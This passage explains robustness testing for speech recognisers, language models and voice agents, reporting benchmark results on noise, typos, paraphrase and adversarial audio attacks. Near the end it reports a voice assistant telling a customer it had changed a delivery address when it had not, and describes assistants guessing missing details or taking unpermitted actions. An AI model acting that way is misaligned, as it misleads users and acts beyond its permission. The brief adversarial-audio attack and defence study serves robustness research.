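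They used it to study test-time adaptation, in which a recogniser adjusts its own weights on the recording it has to transcribe. They trace the idea to computer vision, although speech researchers had been adapting recognisers to unlabelled recordings with MLLR in the 1990s. Part of the adjustment makes the recogniser more certain, by reducing the entropy of its output:

entropy = −Σⱼ Pⱼ log Pⱼ

Pⱼ is the probability the model gives to character j at one moment. An even split between two characters has an entropy of 0.69, and a 90% to 10% split has an entropy of 0.33. An older method, SUTA, starts afresh with each recording. The newer DSUTA also keeps a slowly changing version of the model that retains what it learned from earlier recordings. The table shows WER for a wav2vec 2.0 recogniser trained on LibriSpeech.

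| Test | No adaptation | SUTA | DSUTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours | 120.1% | 112.3% | 36.3% |
| Gaussian noise | 75.6% | 54.5% | 37.0% |
| Air conditioner | 27.7% | 17.4% | 15.4% |
| Shutting door | 19.4% | 15.0% | 15.5% |
| Average of the ten noises | 52.7% | 41.8% | 27.1% |
| Real CHiME-3 recordings | 30.0% | 23.3% | 21.7% |

DSUTA made 35% fewer errors than SUTA on the artificial noises and 7% fewer on the real CHiME-3 recordings. The gain was probably larger on the artificial noises because each one came in a single long run, which suits a method that learns from one recording to the next, whereas the CHiME-3 recordings switched between buses, cafés and streets at random.

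The choice of 5 dB also favoured DSUTA. In air-conditioner noise, DSUTA had a lower WER than SUTA at 0 dB (27.6% against 39.5%) but a higher one at 10 dB (11.5% against 10.6%). The same reversal occurred with the other two noises that Lin and colleagues tested at several levels.

The noise level also differed between papers. An earlier paper by another group reported using 10 dB, but Lin and colleagues found from its code and results that the level was really 5 dB. *SUTA-LM* (Huang, Lin and Lee, 2025) then used 10 dB under the same name, LibriSpeech-C. The unadapted recogniser's WER in air-conditioner noise is 27.7% in one paper and 14.2% in the other, so a reader who compared the two without checking the noise level would mistake the difference for an improvement.

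The 2025 study also compared SUTA with rescoring on both noisy and accented speech. Rescoring leaves the recogniser unchanged and uses a separate language model to pick the most plausible transcript. It had a lower WER for speakers of all six first languages in a collection of non-native English. SUTA had a lower WER on real CHiME-3 noise (23.5% against 26.7%) and on nine of the ten artificial noises. Huang and colleagues then combined the two methods, using the language model to help decide how far to adapt to each recording. This reduced the average WER over all 18 test sets to 19.9%, from 21.3% with SUTA and 22.4% with rescoring.

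## Where does the comparison with speech break down?

When researchers add traffic noise to a recording, the speaker's words stay the same, the noise has a known strength and does not depend on the recogniser, and the number of wrong words is a fair measure of the damage. Tests of other systems often fail to meet one or more of these conditions. Speech tests also fail to meet some of them when the system answers questions or places orders instead of writing a transcript.

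### An edit can change the right answer

A sentence spoken on a noisy street has the same correct transcript as it would in a quiet room, but editing a text can change its correct label. *TCAB* (2022), a collection of attacks on text classifiers, includes an example in which a program replaced "amateurish" with "enthusiastic". The edit made the negative text positive, so a classifier that changed its answer was right, but a test that kept the old label would count the change as an error.

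Such cases are common when someone picks the edits to fool a classifier. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), people tried to make a classifier misjudge a text's sentiment by changing words, and succeeded about half the time. Other people who read the successful edits found the intended sentiment in only 58% of them. In many of the rest, the classifier may have been right to change its answer. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) recommends asking judges whether an edit preserves the meaning, since two texts can look similar and mean different things.

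Ordinary typing errors seldom remove information needed to answer a question. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered the questions in eight standard tests of language models, for example by adding typos, splitting words or paraphrasing. A language model judged 100 altered questions for each combination of test and alteration, and three experts checked samples of the riskiest kinds of alteration. In 99.8% of the judged cases, the question kept all the information needed to answer it.

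The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy four models lost on six multiple-choice tests. Each figure is the loss from the most harmful alteration of its kind.

| Model | Typos, spacing and other word-level changes | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 0.5 |

Paraphrasing the questions did little harm to three of the four models. Romanou and colleagues suggest that this result may overstate the models' robustness, because GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and may have put the questions into more standard language. Reporting only the most harmful alteration makes the losses look larger than those a typical user would see. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be more robust.

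Because each question had many equivalent versions, Romanou and colleagues could estimate how much of a model's performance depended on the wording. They split the variance of its right and wrong answers into two parts:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question

Suppose a model answers one question correctly in all four versions and another in two of four. Its overall accuracy is 75%, and the total variance is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. The variance is 0 within the first question and 0.25 within the second, an average of 0.125, so wording accounts for two thirds of the total. In the study, wording accounted for about half of the variance for most of the openly available models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. These shares are upper limits, because each model answered each version only once and some answers would have changed on a second try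 with the same wording.

### Severity without decibels

In speech recognition, the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) measures every added noise on the same scale, although two noises at 10 dB can differ in how hard they make recognition. The distortion equation also describes how noise at a given level changes the features. No such equation describes a badly worded request or an incomplete medical record. A blood test may be missing from a record because the laboratory lost the sample or because the doctor saw no need for it. A robustness test that deletes results at random imitates only the first case, and the percentage deleted is a poor measure of severity if the only missing result is the one that matters.

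For text, the simplest substitute is the number of errors. Romanou and colleagues found that accuracy fell fairly steadily as they added typos, while extra spaces and line breaks had irregular effects. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) instead sets the probability of a typo. On programming tasks, it puts typos only in the written description, because a typo in the code could make the task invalid.

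A more general measure is edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. Speech recognition scoring counts errors in the same way, but a small edit distance doesn't guarantee a small change in meaning. Adding two letters to "Is this drug safe for children?" gives "Is this drug unsafe for children?" and reverses the answer, while rewording it as "Can children take this medicine without harm?" changes most of the words but keeps the answer. One alternative is to have a model convert each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measure the distance between the lists. According to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), the result depends on the model chosen, especially in specialised fields.

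Raising the severity can also change the right answer, which cannot happen with added noise. *perturber* (2026), a service that generates altered texts, can paraphrase a text by translating it into another language and back. The choice of language sets the severity, because a more distant language changes the wording more, but a stronger paraphrase is also more likely to lose the meaning.

Some researchers give each kind of alteration its own scale. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) sorts alterations into five levels of severity, using a different measure for each family. It reports a model's "collapse point", the first level at which accuracy falls below a fixed fraction of the model's own baseline. If the fraction is 80%, a model that falls from 90% to 70% has collapsed, because its limit is 72%, while a model that falls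 from 60% to 50% has not, because its limit is 48%, even though it is 20 points less accurate than the first. Dividing noisy by clean word error rate (WER) misleads in the same way. *STRONG-VLA* (2026), a study of robots that follow written instructions, measures severity by the share of an instruction that is corrupted. It does not rank misleading instructions inserted by an attacker, because they have no clear order of severity.

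Image researchers have had a similar difficulty, even though they can measure how much each pixel changes. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) describes new corruptions with levels matched to those of ImageNet-C by two measures of similarity between the clean and damaged pictures. At the highest level, the new corruptions were still often harsher than the old ones. A higher level of the same corruption can also do less harm than a lower one. When *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) compared nine models that take both pictures and text, the mildest level of frosted-glass blur did the most harm and the strongest did the least.

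Combinations of alterations are also harder to define for text. Adding a fan and then traffic to a recording gives the same result as adding them in the opposite order, but with text the order can matter. When Romanou and colleagues applied two alterations in succession to the questions for a small Qwen model, the loss in accuracy depended on which came first, and for some pairs it was about 45%.

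### Noise does not choose its moment

Traffic noise does not depend on which words a recogniser is likely to mishear, but an attacker can design a sound to cause the most errors. Random corruptions therefore measure average-case robustness, while attacks test worst-case robustness. Hendrycks and Dietterich made this distinction when they defined ImageNet-C.

Suppose for each recording, one in a thousand faint sounds would make a recogniser fail. Its accuracy would be 99.9% when a faint sound is added at random, but zero when an attacker can find and add the harmful one.

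Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019), in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, tested whether training a model for one of these kinds of robustness also improves the other. They trained small image classifiers to tell apart birds, dogs, insects, primates and fish. They scored each classifier by dividing its accuracy on altered pictures by its accuracy on clean ones, so a score of 1 means no loss of accuracy.

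Laugros and colleagues found that training a classifier on ten common perturbations, including noise, blur, rotation and changes in colour, raised its average score on them from 0.85 to 0.97. It still scored between 0.01 and 0.08 against four attacks designed with full knowledge of the classifier, almost the same as with ordinary training. Training on attacks raised the scores against attacks to between 0.27 and 0.89 but left the average on common perturbations at about 0.85. They concluded that the two kinds of robustness are independent.

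Their second result is an average of gains and losses. The table compares ordinary training with training on one of the stronger attacks.

| Perturbation | Ordinary training | Training on attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Blur | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Translation | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Brightness | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Loss of contrast | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Average of all ten | 0.85 | 0.85 |

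The two kinds of robustness are therefore related, but the direction of the relationship depends on the perturbation. Seven of ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions are noise or blur, so training on attacks would probably look more useful on that benchmark than on these ten.

Results for speech are similar. In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) studied recognisers that an organisation has adapted from a public model and keeps private. They computed faint sounds that mislead the public model and played them to the private one. They limited the added sound to an SNR of 27 dB, or about 1/500 of the power of the speech. They also tested a defence that includes such sounds in the training data. The table gives WER on Polish sentences, with ordinary babble noise for comparison.

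| Recogniser | Training | Clean | Babble, 15 dB | Attack, 27 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper medium | Ordinary | 9.6% | 12.9% | 86.7% |
| Whisper medium | With defence | 12.0% | 13.2% | 24.2% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | Ordinary | 12.2% | 22.6% | 86.2% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | With defence | 16.8% | 20.7% | 24.8% |
| MMS | Ordinary | 8.9% | 15.6% | 84.0% |
| MMS | With defence | 10.7% | 14.1% | 17.2% |

The babble was about 16 times as powerful as the attack but did far less harm. A developer who had tested Whisper only in babble would have had no warning of the 86.7%. Whisper's defended version made slightly more errors in babble than the ordinary version, although it looks more robust if one counts only the rise in errors from clean speech (1.2 points against 3.3). The defence reduced the other two recognisers' errors in babble but increased their errors on clean speech. They may have improved in babble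 because the training sounds resembled a faint, steady hiss, so the defence partly worked as ordinary noise training.

Removing noise before recognition was a weak defence. With a standard denoiser in front of the ordinarily trained Whisper, the attack still produced a word error rate (WER) of 64.2%. The special training doesn't solve the worst case either, since the defended Whisper's WER rose to 57.5% when Nafez and colleagues gave the attacker full access to it.

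### When a misheard word becomes an action

*Voice Agents under Acoustic Stress* (Ivry, Chang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who says "Please send a package to fifteen Oak Street". Hearing "fifty" instead of "fifteen" and missing the word "please" are each one error in eight words, a word error rate (WER) of 12.5%, but only the first sends the package to the wrong house. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point with a booking code, where one wrong character barely affects the WER but makes the code useless to the caller.

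Newer tests therefore score what the assistant does with the speech. *TELEVAL* (2025) tests whether Chinese voice assistants still reply suitably under 11 acoustic conditions, such as echo, lost data and background talkers. *SQuTR* (2026) tests spoken searches, whose results got steadily worse as noise rose, regardless of the recogniser's size. For open-ended replies, researchers often use another model as the judge. *Audio Judge* (Manakul, Gan and colleagues, 2025) found that such judges cope well with noise but are biased by the length of an answer and the order of the candidates.

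Bogavelli and colleagues also used such judges for parts of their scoring, but not to decide whether a task was complete. A simulated customer phoned 12 voice systems with tasks such as rebooking a flight, and the researchers checked whether the company's database was correct after each call. Seven systems were cascades, which pass a recogniser's transcript to a language model and read its reply aloud. Three took in speech and produced speech directly. Coffee-shop noise lowered the share of completed tasks by 10 points for the cascades and 4 for the direct systems. Noise and a French accent together lowered it by 19 points for the cascades and no more than 5 for the direct systems.

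A cascade's language model never receives the sound, so it can't recover a name that the recogniser got wrong. Across the seven cascades, accuracy on names, dates and codes correlated strongly with task completion (0.93). But seven is a small sample, and the systems with better recognisers may also have had better language models. Noise made the direct systems worse at judging when to speak.

In *τ-Voice*, Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) separated the causes of failure further. They tested three direct systems, released between December 2025 and February 2026, on customer-service tasks over a simulated phone line. The table shows the share of the 114 retail tasks that each system completed.

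| Condition | Google | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean speech, American accents | 45% | 71% | 48% |
| With noise and lost or muffled sound | 40% | 67% | 46% |
| With varied accents | 44% | 60% | 30% |
| With interruptions and asides | 33% | 57% | 52% |
| All of these | 30% | 45% | 39% |

Noise alone lowered scores by 2 to 4 points, which is only a handful of tasks, so chance could explain much of the drop. Accents and interruptions lowered scores more, though not for every system. The accents came from synthetic voices, and Ray and colleagues treat those results as indicative only. Even with clean speech, the best assistant completed 51% of the 278 tasks. In text, GPT-5, which reasons before it answers, completed 85%, and GPT-4.1, which does not, completed 54%.

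Two people then examined 48 failed conversations on tasks that most of the systems had completed with clean speech. They traced 16 failures to misheard words and 16 to faulty reasoning. Often the assistant could not take down the customer's name or e-mail address, even when the customer spelled it out, so it could not open the account. In one conversation, the assistant told the customer that it had changed a delivery address when it had not.

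An error in a single request has fewer chances to cause further errors. *From Text to Voice* (Laskar, 2026) converted written requests into speech and checked whether models chose the right software function. On one of its two collections, scores were only 1.8 to 4.8 points lower than with text. Ivry and colleagues report that added noise changed the results only modestly.

When a system has to act on speech, altering the audio can again change the right answer. If noise completely covers the house number, the correct transcript is still "fifteen", but the correct action is to ask for the number. Ivry and colleagues therefore distinguish changes that leave enough information to act, changes that remove that information, and changes that alter the answer, such as adding a voice when the task is to count speakers.

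They propose testing the same assistant on an original recording and on a copy with the number silenced. An assistant that guesses "fifteen" and happens to be right fails, because it had no permission to guess. An assistant that orders to the wrong address also fails, even if it later corrects the order. In their invented example, 80% of the calls with the silenced number end with the right order, but only 60% do so without a forbidden step. The test also counts the extra questions the user has to answer, because otherwise an assistant that always asked for confirmation would look perfectly safe.

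### Why everyday tests are still useful

Tests with ordinary noise are still useful, because people talk to assistants in cafés and make typing mistakes every day, and most of them will never meet an attacker. For someone captioning Polish videos, the 12.9% error rate in babble is a better forecast than the 86.7% under attack, which applies only if someone has tampered with the sound. The worst case matters more to a bank that accepts spoken instructions, because a thief has a reason to look for it.

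Everyday tests can also change which system a buyer should choose. In Romanou and colleagues' experiments, a single alteration changed the ranking of six openly available models in 63% of cases. But the new ranking is useful to a buyer only if the test resembles everyday use. Llama 3.1 8B lost 21.6 points to the most harmful extra characters around a question, such as quotation marks or blank lines, and 9.4 points to the most harmful word-level change. If its users make many typos and seldom add stray quotation marks, the smaller loss matters more.
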